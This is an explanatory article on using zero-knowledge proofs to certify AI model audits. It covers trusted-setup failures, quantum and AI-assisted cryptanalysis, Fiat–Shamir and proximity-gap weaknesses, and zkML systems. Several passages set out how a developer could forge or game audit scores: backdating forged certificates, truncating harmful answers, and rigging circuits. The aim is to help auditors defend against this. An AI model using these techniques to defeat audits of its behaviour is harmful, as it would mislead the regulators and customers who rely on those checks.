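Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, noticed the error on 1 March 2018. The company took the transcript offline and pretended to have deleted it by accident. Gabizon proposed an emergency switch to new parameters. His colleague Sean Bowe suggested hiding the fix in a planned upgrade that would introduce Groth16 and parameters from a new ceremony, and the team agreed. As far as the company knows, only four people knew of the flaw until the upgrade took effect on 28 October 2018. The company disclosed the flaw to the public in February 2019.

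Any expert could have found the error in the published paper, but for years nobody did. Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research found a different mistake in the same paper in 2015. Zcash's cryptographers later tried to write a security proof for the system and missed the flaw. BCTV14 had no dedicated security proof and relied mainly on its similarity to an earlier system. Groth16 has several independent proofs, which is a good reason for an auditor to prefer it.

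Nobody can tell from the proofs alone whether a counterfeiter used the flaw, and Zcash's private transactions hide the amounts, so the company looked for indirect evidence. The amounts entering and leaving the private pool are public. If more coins had left than had entered, some must have been counterfeit. The company saw no sign of this, but a counterfeiter who withdrew less than honest users had left in the pool would have gone unnoticed. The company also searched the blockchain for a trace that an attack might have left, and found none.

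Its other argument was that very few people had the skill to discover such a flaw. That argument is weaker now that AI can help find flaws. In May 2026, the researcher Taylor Hornby used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model to find a flaw in Orchard, a newer Zcash system that has no setup secret. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* reports that Hornby also used the model to write a working exploit, which produced undetectable counterfeits in a local test. Zcash's developers fixed the flaw within days. But the fix doesn't rule out earlier use of the flaw, as the Zcash organisation Shielded Labs acknowledged in The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply*.

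### Somebody computes the secret again

Deleting every share of t removes the copies, but the public parameters still determine t because they include E(1) and E(t), and only one value of t fits both. Finding that value means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which a large enough quantum computer could do with an algorithm Peter Shor devised in 1994.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, calls this an on-setup attack. The attacker needs the quantum computer only once, and can then forge proofs on an ordinary computer or sell the secret to people without access to a quantum one. The secret keeps working until a new setup replaces the parameters.

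Adding contributors to a ceremony doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker computes the secret t from the final parameters and doesn't need anybody's share. Ethereum's ceremony had 141,416 contributions, but t is no harder to compute than if there had been only one. Outsiders couldn't see the attack, since it happens offline and leaves the parameters unchanged.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could solve the problem in 18 to 23 minutes. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) puts that qubit count at roughly a twentieth of earlier estimates. The computation takes 1,200 to 1,450 reliable "logical" qubits, and the machine has to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each one because physical qubits make errors. Google withheld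 the details of its method and instead published a zero-knowledge proof of the figures. The first version of the proof contained a bug that let Trail of Bits forge a proof of better figures.

The estimate applies to secp256k1, the curve that protects Bitcoin payments. KZG and Groth16 need curves with pairings, for which Babbush and colleagues have made no rigorous estimate. They expect an attack on the curve that Veil Cash and FoomCash used to need moderately more computing resources. Attacking BLS12-381, the larger curve used in Ethereum's ceremony, would require some parts of the quantum memory to be 50 percent bigger. They still expect the first machines that can break elliptic curves to be able to break BLS12-381.

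Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes a design by the start-up Oratomic that would need only 10,000 physical qubits but take three years to break a 256-bit curve. A version with 26,000 qubits would take 10 days, but it relies on more speculative assumptions about future hardware. Three years is far too slow to steal a payment in transit, but it could be fast enough to attack a setup, because parameters can stay in use for many years. Perpetual Powers of Tau, for example, has been running since 2019.

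*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) showed how to split the computation for secp256k1 into 102 shorter runs. Each run needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. Google's versions use 70 or 90 million Toffoli gates in a single run. The 102 runs use more in total, about 1.2 billion, but the machine only has to keep errors under control for one short run at a time.

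Today's quantum computers are much too small for any of this. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. IBM announced a 520-qubit processor in November 2026 and plans to connect two of them in 2027 (Ramesh, 2026, *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor*). That is about a thousandth of the number in Google's estimate. Oratomic's co-founder has built an array of 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but according to Physics World, nobody had yet computed with it.

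Logical qubits are probably a better measure of progress. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that the largest trial in an experiment by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits, 1 percent of what the attack needs. The experimenters said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation.

Babbush and colleagues warn against predicting a date from such counts, because the field advances in jumps as engineers remove particular obstacles. They also doubt that the owner of the first capable machine would announce it, and suggest that blockchain activity might be the first sign of it. Google aims to move its own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029.

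A faster method for ordinary computers would also expose t, and people are now using AI to help look for one. In December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed cryptographic findings, which the agencies did not consider an immediate, widespread threat, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum*, a news page. Those findings may not concern elliptic curves.

An attacker might make the effort to recover t without any interest in AI audits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that assets worth about 15 million ether depend on systems exposed through Ethereum's setup. If an audit uses the same parameters, whoever recovers t to attack those systems can also forge audit scores.

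### What happens to certificates already issued

Suppose a developer holds a certificate from 2026 that puts the number of harmful answers at 5, and the setup behind it later turns out to be broken. The certificate's value depends on who could have forged it in 2026.

| What went wrong | Can an outsider see it? | Who could forge, and from when | Certificates already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody kept the secret | Not unless the holder reveals it | The holder, from the start | All are in doubt |
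| Somebody skipped the second phase | Yes, in the verification key | Anybody, from the start | The proofs are worthless as evidence |
| The setup published too much | Only through expert analysis | Anybody with the extra values who understood the flaw, from publication | Those issued after publication are in doubt |
| Somebody recomputed the secret | No | Whoever has the secret, from the day of the computation | Those that are provably older still count |

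A certificate with a reliable date can therefore still be trusted after a quantum attack. If someone sues the developer in 2036 over harm that the model did in 2026, the developer could buy the recovered secret, forge a proof of 5 and claim that the proof is ten years old. A public register that stored a hash of every certificate on the day of issue would expose the lie, because the forged certificate's hash would be missing from the 2026 entries.

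The register needs dates that a quantum computer can't forge, so ordinary elliptic-curve signatures aren't enough. One option is to put the hashes in Bitcoin's blockchain, since Babbush and colleagues see no practical quantum threat to Bitcoin mining for several decades. The dates don't help if the developer already had the means to forge in 2026.

The developer can also issue a new proof under a sound setup. This requires the original weights, prompts and answers, and any random numbers the model used to choose its words. It doesn't matter if the prompts have since leaked, because the new proof is about the original test.

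The type of commitment matters. If the original certificate fixed the weights and prompts with an ordinary hash, the developer still can't substitute others. If it used a KZG commitment, anyone with the setup secret can open it to different values, so a new proof might describe a different model. Auditors who use KZG should also publish an ordinary hash.

A developer whose real count was 14 can't honestly reissue a proof of 5, and may claim to have deleted the weights. An audit contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep all the files for as long as the certificate is meant to be valid. With those files, the auditor could also have the test run again. Audits have no equivalent of Zcash's pool total, because a false score doesn't make any public balance incorrect.

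Zcash had another advantage, since a network upgrade could make everybody stop accepting the old proofs at the same time. Audit certificates sit in the files of customers and regulators, who may keep trusting them until someone warns them. An auditor who discovers a flaw like the one in BCTV14 has to warn them, but the warning could also teach others how to forge certificates. After its upgrade, Electric Coin Company could safely put the old transcript back online, because the network no longer accepted proofs made with those parameters. An auditor who republished such a transcript would let anybody pass off backdated certificates as real, unless a register had recorded the real ones.

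The Zcash flaw didn't affect privacy, and recovering t wouldn't expose the weights either. Encrypted messages are more vulnerable. If the auditor sent the 100 prompts to the developer using elliptic-curve encryption, anyone who had recorded the traffic could read them once a large quantum computer existed.

Auditors should worry more about quantum computers the longer a result has to last. A score that helps customers choose a model may matter only until a newer model replaces that one, perhaps within a year. But a score that might be used as evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation could have to remain reliable for ten years or more, well past Google's 2029 target. In that case, the auditor can start with a proof system that doesn't depend on elliptic curves, or require the developer to make a second proof with such a system while the files still exist.

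## Does a proof system without a ceremony need no trust?

A proof system without a ceremony still needs trust. Transparent proof systems take their public parameters from public randomness, so there is no setup secret that someone must be trusted to delete. Their security depends on hash functions, hard mathematical problems and sometimes unproven conjectures. Researchers disproved several of those conjectures in late 2025. Some products also convert their transparent proofs into Groth16 proofs as a last step, and Groth16 proofs require a ceremony.

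### Points with no known relation

Inner-product arguments use elliptic curves, as KZG does, but their parameters are unrelated points hashed from public constants. Readers can repeat the hashing, so they don't have to trust whoever chose the points. In the earlier example, the developer's polynomial is 3x + 11, whose value at x = 1 is the true count of 14. The developer commits to it by publishing 11P + 3Q, where P and Q are two of the hashed points.

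The commitment is binding as long as nobody knows how P and Q relate. If the developer knew that Q = 4P, they could work out that the commitment equals 11P + 12P = 23P and find another polynomial that gives the same point. One is 6x − 1, because −P + 24P = 23P, and its value at 1 is 5. Finding the factor 4 means solving the discrete logarithm problem. A quantum computer that could recover a setup secret could solve this too, so dropping the ceremony doesn't help against quantum attacks.

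The developer could open the commitment by publishing 11 and 3, but for a real model that would reveal millions of secret numbers. Instead, the two sides shorten the list in rounds. In each round, the prover sends two points, the verifier replies with a random number, and the prover uses that number to merge the two halves of the list. Twenty rounds reduce a million coefficients to one. In Bulletproofs, a system from 2017, a proof covering a million multiplication steps takes 53 elements of about 32 bytes each, or 1.7 kilobytes.

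Checking is slow because the verifier also has to merge the million public points, which can take seconds, while a Groth16 proof takes milliseconds to check. The halo2 library from Electric Coin Company can postpone the merging and do it once for many proofs. An auditor can't tell from the name halo2 whether there was a ceremony, because a widely used version replaces the inner-product argument with KZG, which needs one.

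Zcash's Orchard uses the mode without a ceremony, which didn't protect it from the counterfeiting flaw that Hornby found.

### Random checks on a long list

Hash-based systems don't use elliptic curves. Most use FRI, a test that Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2018, or one of its successors. Such a system is usually called a STARK, for scalable transparent argument of knowledge.

The developer first computes far more values of the polynomial than are needed to determine it. Two values determine the line 3x + 11, but the developer computes eight, for x = 2 to 9: 17, 20, 23, 26, 29, 32, 35 and 38. The developer then hashes the values in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, is the commitment. To reveal one value, the developer supplies it with the few neighbouring hashes that connect it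 to the root.

The verifier tests the claim that f(1) = 14 by subtracting 14 from a revealed value and dividing by x − 1. Every position gives 3, for instance (20 − 14)/2 and (38 − 14)/8. If the developer instead claims that f(1) = 5, the eight results are 12, 7.5, 6, 5.25, 4.8, 4.5, about 4.29 and 4.125. These are all different, so any constant the developer names will match at most one of the eight positions, and a single random check will catch the lie at least seven times in eight.

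A cleverer developer could commit to a mixed list, with half of the values from 3x + 11 and half from 3x + 2, which equals 5 at x = 1. Each check then has only an even chance of landing on a bad position. After 100 checks, the chance that the developer goes undetected is one in 2¹⁰⁰, so the verifier can still be confident after looking at a tiny part of a very long list.

With a longer polynomial, the results should also follow a polynomial, so there is no single constant to compare them with. The prover therefore folds the polynomial repeatedly until only a constant is left. Each fold separates the even powers from the odd ones, multiplies the odd part by a random number from the verifier and adds the two parts. With the random number 2, for example, 3x + 11 becomes 11 + 2 × 3 = 17. The prover commits to each shorter list before learning the next random number, and the verifier checks at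 random positions that each list follows from the previous one.

The hashes make these proofs large. In a tree with a million entries, each revealed value needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, so 100 checks take up to 64 kilobytes for one tree. A proof uses several trees.

| System | Setup secret | Typical proof size | Work to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One for each circuit, plus the first phase | 128 or 192 bytes | Milliseconds |
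| PLONK with KZG | One, reusable | About 560 bytes | Milliseconds |
| Inner-product arguments | None | About 1 to 10 kilobytes | Grows in step with the computation |
| FRI and STARKs | None | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Milliseconds, growing slowly |

A few hundred kilobytes is no problem in an audit report but is expensive on a blockchain, where every computer in the network has to handle it.

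Secrecy needs a separate check. The revealed values come from polynomials that encode the weights and the answers, so the prover has to mix in random numbers to mask them. Some blockchain systems leave out the masking because they are only meant to confirm public transactions quickly. An auditor should ask whether a "ZK" product provides zero knowledge.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

In all of these exchanges, the verifier supplies random numbers after the prover has committed. A published certificate has no live verifier, so the prover computes the numbers by hashing everything sent so far. This is the Fiat–Shamir transform, devised by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir in 1986. Anyone can repeat the hashing later to confirm that the prover didn't simply choose convenient numbers. eth-act, an Ethereum engineering project, describes the transform as a layer that many modern systems share.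 PLONK needs both the transform and a ceremony, but Groth16 doesn't need the transform.

Fiat–Shamir gives a dishonest developer more chances to pass. A live verifier would notice a thousand failed attempts. When the random numbers come from a hash, the developer can fail in private, change an irrelevant detail of the commitment to get new numbers, and publish only an attempt that passes. The chance of passing by luck therefore has to be so small that even a vast number of attempts won't help.

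The hash must also cover everything that matters, including the claimed score. If a programmer leaves the score out, a developer may be able to compute the random numbers first and then solve for a false score that fits them. Programmers keep making this kind of mistake. *Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues, 2025) lists work from 2012, 2020 and 2023 on attacks against insecure implementations of Fiat–Shamir.

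Even when the implementation is flawless, security proofs assume that the hash is a perfectly random function. A real hash is a short program, and the computation under audit can run it too. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this in 2025 to attack proof systems based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer and so suits neural networks. Their circuit computes the Fiat–Shamir hash, which lets a dishonest prover get a false output accepted. They also showed that for any program, someone can write a second one with exactly the same outputs and then prove a false output for it.

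The attack matters for audits that use GKR, though it doesn't break FRI. If the developer writes the program that counts harmful answers, the auditor can run it on thousands of examples, get the right count every time and still accept a forged proof later. The auditor should write the program or examine its code, because testing alone can't reveal this kind of rigging.

### Proofs for one verifier

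An auditor can avoid Fiat–Shamir by supplying the randomness in person. The developer then gets one attempt per session, and the auditor sees every failure. A one-in-a-trillion chance of cheating successfully would be low enough here, but far too high for a proof the developer can retry in private.

Some proof systems go further and give the auditor secret numbers. Suppose the auditor picks 7 and 3, and the true count is 14. The developer receives a tag on the true count, 7 × 14 + 3 = 101, through a protocol that hides the auditor's numbers from the developer and the count from the auditor. To claim a count of 5, the developer would need the tag 7 × 5 + 3 = 38, which it can't work out without knowing the 7. These systems usually need less computation and memory than publicly checkable proofs, which is useful for large models, but the developer and auditor have to exchange much more data.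 The tagging protocol also relies on its own assumptions, typically that certain equations with random errors are hard to solve.

No ceremony is necessary, but nobody else can rely on a recording of the session, because the auditor holds a secret that makes it possible to produce a valid tag for any number. The auditor can still be confident in the result, but customers and regulators have to trust the auditor, and an auditor who colludes with the developer can fabricate the whole record. A regulator who wants independent evidence has to run another session with fresh secret numbers, and the developer has to do the work again.

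### The conjecture behind shorter proofs

A prover usually has many lists to test, and testing them one by one would be slow. With two lists f and g, the prover tests only the combination f + z × g, where z is a random number from the verifier. A prover could cheat if a bad list often produced a combination that looked good. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, describe a property that rules this out, called the proximity gap. A list is valid here if it contains the values of a sufficiently short polynomial. Roughly, if enough of the combinations are close to valid lists, then f and g are close to valid lists too.

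The distance that counts as "close" determines how many positions the verifier has to check. In the example, the developer wrote eight values where two would have been enough, so the necessary fraction of the list, R, is 1/4. Mathematicians have proved the property up to a distance of 1 − √R, known as the Johnson radius. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) uses this radius as its starting point. When R is 1/4, the proof covers lists that differ from valid ones in up to half of their positions. Each check then adds one bit of security, so a target of 100 bits takes 100 checks.

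Many designers assumed, though nobody had proved it, that the property holds almost up to 1 − R, which cryptographers call capacity. In the example that is three quarters of the positions, so each check would add two bits of security, 50 checks would be enough, and the proofs would be about half as long.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) showed that three conjectures of this type are false. They came from the main paper on proximity gaps, a newer test called WHIR, and a variant of FRI called DEEP-FRI. The disproof of the DEEP-FRI conjecture followed from results already in the literature. According to *FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Bound via Threshold Halving* (Chai and Fan, 2026), Kambiré independently disproved the capacity conjecture.

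So far, the new results seem to affect only the far end of the range. Crites and Stewart proposed replacement conjectures that stop slightly short of capacity, and according to a summary by the podcast Zero Knowledge, the results "slightly degrade" the conjectured security. A disproof removes the reason for believing that forgery is as hard as the designers said, but it doesn't by itself produce a forged proof.

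*Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026), a survey updated in July, describes what happens between the Johnson radius and the new limits as an open question. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a $1 million prize for answers. Chai and Fan proved a guarantee beyond the Johnson radius without relying on any conjecture, but in the example it gives less than 0.7 bits per check. The older proof already gives one bit per check, so the new one wouldn't reduce the number of checks.

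An auditor can avoid this question by requiring parameters that rely only on proved results, though this makes the system's proofs longer. Published soundness proofs can also contain errors. Garreta, Mohnblatt and Wagner had to correct a mistake in *A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI* (2025) within two weeks of submitting it. Ariel Gabizon, who had found the Zcash flaw seven years earlier, spotted the mistake.

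### What 20 bits are worth

A proof system has n bits of security if an attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts to forge a proof. Kadianakis (2025) warned in the Ethereum Foundation statement *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that, after the disproofs, a system advertised at 100 bits "might actually be 80". Losing 20 bits makes forgery about a million (2²⁰) times easier.

Whether 80 bits are still enough depends on the attacker's computing power, and AI developers own some of the world's largest collections of computers. Suppose a developer has a million chips, each able to try 20 billion hashes per second, and each attempt takes only one hash. The last column of the table instead uses 10²¹ hashes per second, about what the whole Bitcoin network reached in 2025 with specialised machines.

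| Security | A million AI chips | Bitcoin-scale machines |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 2 years | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 2 million years | 40 years |
| 128 bits | 540 trillion years | 11 billion years |

A real attempt takes more than one hash, and Bitcoin machines can't run this attack, so the danger is lower than the table shows. Still, 80 bits leave little margin for a certificate that has to last ten years, particularly if another conjecture fails in that time.

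Restoring 20 bits in a new proof takes little extra computation. If each check provides one bit, the prover can add 20 checks. The prover can also use "grinding", which means searching for a number whose hash begins with 20 zeros in binary. The search takes about a million hashes. An honest prover does it once, but a forger has to repeat it for every attempt. Neither method strengthens a certificate that the auditor has already issued.

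The Ethereum Foundation wants its zkVM suppliers to stop relying on conjectures. Kadianakis set targets of 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 kibibytes (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes), and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 kibibytes. Teams enter their parameters into a public calculator called soundcalc, which estimates security from the latest proved bounds and known attacks. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) brought the final deadline forward to early December. They also asked each team to submit, by 1 December, a written argument that the parts of its zkVM are secure in combination.

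That deadline has only just arrived, so an auditor shouldn't assume that any zkVM has met it. A supplier who claims 128 provable bits should be able to show both the calculator's result and the written argument.

In November, the Ethereum Foundation's Justin Drake announced the complete formal verification of leanVM, a small zkVM for compressing signatures, according to 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026). Formal verification proves mathematically that code matches its specification, but it doesn't settle conjectures about the specification itself. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that leanVM uses WHIR. Its security level therefore still depends on whether its parameters stay within the proved range.

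### A ceremony inside the wrapper

RISC Zero and SP1 are zkVMs that make hash-based proofs, so their suppliers can correctly describe the core technology as transparent. Both also offer a shorter proof for blockchains. To make it, the prover runs the STARK verifier inside a Groth16 circuit and publishes a Groth16 proof that the STARK passed. This wrapper shrinks the proof from hundreds of kilobytes to a few hundred bytes, but it requires a trusted setup.

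RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Security* explains that the company held a second-phase ceremony for its wrapper and used an outside team's software to limit its own ability to cheat. L2BEAT rated SP1's ceremony red.

A leaked wrapper secret would do more damage than a leak from a ceremony for a single test. The wrapper's circuit checks STARKs for every program the zkVM can run, so anyone with the secret could forge results for any audit that accepts wrapped proofs, including audits designed after the ceremony.

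A reader can easily miss a wrapper that needs a trusted setup, because the report may say that the auditor used a transparent zkVM while the attached proof is a Groth16 proof. Size is a good clue, since a STARK won't fit into 200 or 300 bytes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Realtime proving* (2025) rules out such wrappers for final proofs on the Foundation's own network. An auditor can do the same and ask for the inner proof, which the prover has to produce anyway.

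The wrapper also adds an elliptic curve. RISC Zero and SP1 both use BN254, the curve behind Veil Cash and FoomCash, because Ethereum has built-in operations for it. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026, Drake and his colleague Antonio Sanso warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers". Drake thought well-resourced adversaries could carry out attacks. He and Sanso urged users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service whose pools held about $444 million, to withdraw their money. According to Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026), the Foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe. The reports describe no theft.

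The Perpetual Powers of Tau and Aztec Ignition ceremonies also produced parameters for BN254. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms on that curve can recover the ceremonies' setup secrets. Auditors should stop accepting Groth16 proofs on BN254, and developers who kept the inner STARKs should publish them for certificates they have already issued.

### How far to rely on young assumptions

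Cryptographers trust a hard problem partly because many people have tried to solve it and failed. AI can now add a lot of effort in a short time. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field.

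The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version by a factor of 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the original strength. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it.

No proof system described here uses HAWK's underlying problem, so the attack doesn't directly weaken any of them. The way Claude found the attack is more worrying. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by an outside cryptographer, points out that Claude combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without inventing new mathematics. Other young schemes could have similar weaknesses. According to the post, public-key problems are much more promising targets for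 AI than ciphers, because they need a neat mathematical structure, while designers deliberately make ciphers messy.

By that reasoning, a STARK that uses an old, messy hash such as SHA-256 should be fairly safe. But many zkVMs use Poseidon, a newer hash with a clean algebraic structure, because a circuit can compute it in roughly a hundredth of the steps. Anthropic reported improving attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, or about three bits. It also improved attacks on SHA-1, an old and messy hash, by less than a factor of ten, so this result alone doesn't show that Poseidon is weaker. In November, the Foundation's researchers chose a single hash for Ethereum's quantum-resistant upgrade. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that this hash builds on one Ethereum already uses.

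The remaining proximity-gap conjectures look more exposed. They are cleanly stated, and a single counterexample can disprove one, as happened in July when Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A counterexample is also easy to check, but subtler attacks take much longer to assess. Anthropic says that Claude found an improved attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher in a week, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. Auditors may therefore have to decide what to do about a certificate before experts agree on whether an attack works.

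Published results may also understate what AI can do. Birch notes that cryptography was missing from a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI released, and that anyone who could break an important system would have reason to keep quiet. In *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, Baird (2026) reports that the US agencies that saw no immediate, widespread threat in December still urged organisations to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

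For a score that matters only for a few months, a new hash function and a reasonable security margin are probably acceptable. A certificate that may end up in court ten years later should use an unwrapped STARK with 128 bits of provable security and a well-studied hash, even though the proof takes longer to produce. The auditor could also require two proofs from zkVMs with different hashes and different code, and accept the score only if both pass. Using different code is important because the code matters as much as the mathematics. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM security overview* warns that if every zkVM relied on the same proof library, using several would offer much less protection than it appears to.

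## What does a valid proof about a model leave unproved?

A valid proof establishes one exact statement. For the developer whose model gave 14 harmful answers, the statement might be that a program with a certain verification key, given weights and prompts that match certain commitments, output the number 5. Customers want to know whether the model they use is likely to give harmful answers, which is a broader question. A developer can exploit this difference without breaking any cryptography. Suppose the program counts harmful answers with an automatic classifier, and the classifier misses nine of the 14. The developer can then run the program honestly and produce a proof of 5 that passes every check.

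### From training data to audit result

ZKAUDIT, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt to prove more of the steps behind an audit. The developer first publishes a hash of every training example. A public source of random numbers then sets the order of the examples in training, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The developer trains the model, proves that each batch changed the weights exactly as the training algorithm prescribes, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

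After that, an outsider can propose an audit function, which is any program that computes a result from the data or the weights. The developer runs it and publishes the result with a proof. The proof also hashes the weights, so the developer can't train one model and audit another.

The team tested this on small models. One audit estimated how highly a recommender trained on 900,188 film ratings ranked a given film, which could reveal whether a company was suppressing that film. Estimating the film's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Another audit, which cost $108, compared the 1,020 flower photographs used to train an image classifier with a copyright holder's work.

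The costs in the paper's summary, $10 and $108, cover only the audit function. Proofs of training start at $282. An audit that had to train the recommender twice, to see how changed inputs would affect it, cost $8,456.

A long training run can need millions of linked proofs, and one forged proof could invalidate the result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that linking so many proofs lowers the security level by about 25 bits, so components with 128-bit security provide about 103 bits overall.

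The ZKAUDIT paper names two limits. The proofs show that the model learned from the committed data, but outsiders never see the data, so somebody could have planted examples that make the model misbehave. ZKAUDIT also reveals the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. An appendix adds that a complete audit needs evidence that the input data are valid and that the developer converted them correctly into the model's input format.

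### Is "trustless" the right word?

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their audits "trustless" and say they work "without any assumptions of trust". They also call the guarantees unconditional in the same sentence that mentions standard cryptographic assumptions.

ZKAUDIT makes its proofs with halo2 and can use either of two commitment schemes. The team concentrated on KZG because its proofs are smaller. The KZG version takes its parameters from Perpetual Powers of Tau, which had over 75 participants at the time, and its proofs can be trusted only if at least one participant was honest. At least one probably was, but the parameters are for the BN254 curve, so the Ethereum Foundation researchers' warning about that curve applies to them too.

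The inner-product version needs no setup ceremony but still relies on an elliptic curve. Both versions also depend on a hash function that behaves like a random one and on halo2 code without serious errors.

People who work on blockchains often use "trustless" to mean that nobody has to rely on one named party, and both versions fit that definition. No third party sees the weights or the data either, which removes a real obstacle to audits. But a regulator who reads "without any assumptions of trust" would get the wrong idea, particularly about the KZG version. Trail of Bits, a security company, describes zero-knowledge systems more accurately when it writes that they "redistribute trust" to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptography experts. An audit report could say that no outsider has to see the developer's secrets, and then list what readers have to rely on.

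### Larger models, mostly without ceremonies

Proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a given output, have improved much faster than proofs of training. A 2024 system took about an hour to prove one run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026). A year later, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026).

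Sable, Solberg's own proof system for language models, appeared in November 2026. FlashProve appeared the same month. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it as a way for users to check which model answered them. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time. The older systems ezkl and zkLLM are often used for comparison.

| System | Setup ceremony | Largest model in the cited tests | Proving time | Figures from |
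|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAUDIT | Yes with KZG, no with inner-product arguments | MobileNet v2, a small image classifier | Up to 328 seconds to train on one image | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues |
| ezkl | Yes, by default | 250,000 weights | Limited by memory in later tests | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| zkLLM | No | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes | Solberg |
| NanoZK | No | Layers as wide as those of the smallest GPT-2 | About 6 seconds for part of a layer | *NanoZK* |
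| Sable | No | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | No | 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active at a time | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

A token is a word or part of a word. The times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they allow only a rough comparison of speed.

The ceremony column also needs explanation. By default, ezkl uses halo2 with KZG, which requires a ceremony. In *NanoZK*'s tests, ezkl's proofs grew past 14 megabytes before it ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine. zkLLM needs no ceremony because it uses Hyrax commitments, whose parameters are points with no known relation, although Solberg describes its commitment as pairing-based. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model that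 also needs no trusted setup.

Sable and FlashProve are hash-based, so their proofs are large. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 mebibytes, and a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and found that the proof was only 183 kilobytes but took 388 seconds to make.

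Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for a mid-sized model. Solberg puts a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving all 100 answers in the audit would cost about $6.40. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

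FlashProve hides the weights, but its proofs cover less of each answer. By default, a proof confirms only that a single token is the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer against a looser standard. According to Solberg, an answer that somebody has cut short still passes. The developer with 14 harmful answers could cut off nine of them just before the harmful part. An auditor can prevent this by requiring each answer to end with the model's stop signal, and requiring a proof for that token too. Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, including the rule for stopping.

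### An integer copy of the model

Both systems prove computations of a slightly different model from the one developers normally run. Graphics chips calculate with floating-point numbers and round after each step, but proof systems need exact whole numbers. The developer therefore converts the model to fixed-point arithmetic and replaces functions such as exponentials with tables. With an agreed scale of 1,000, for example, the converted model might store 0.37 as 370.

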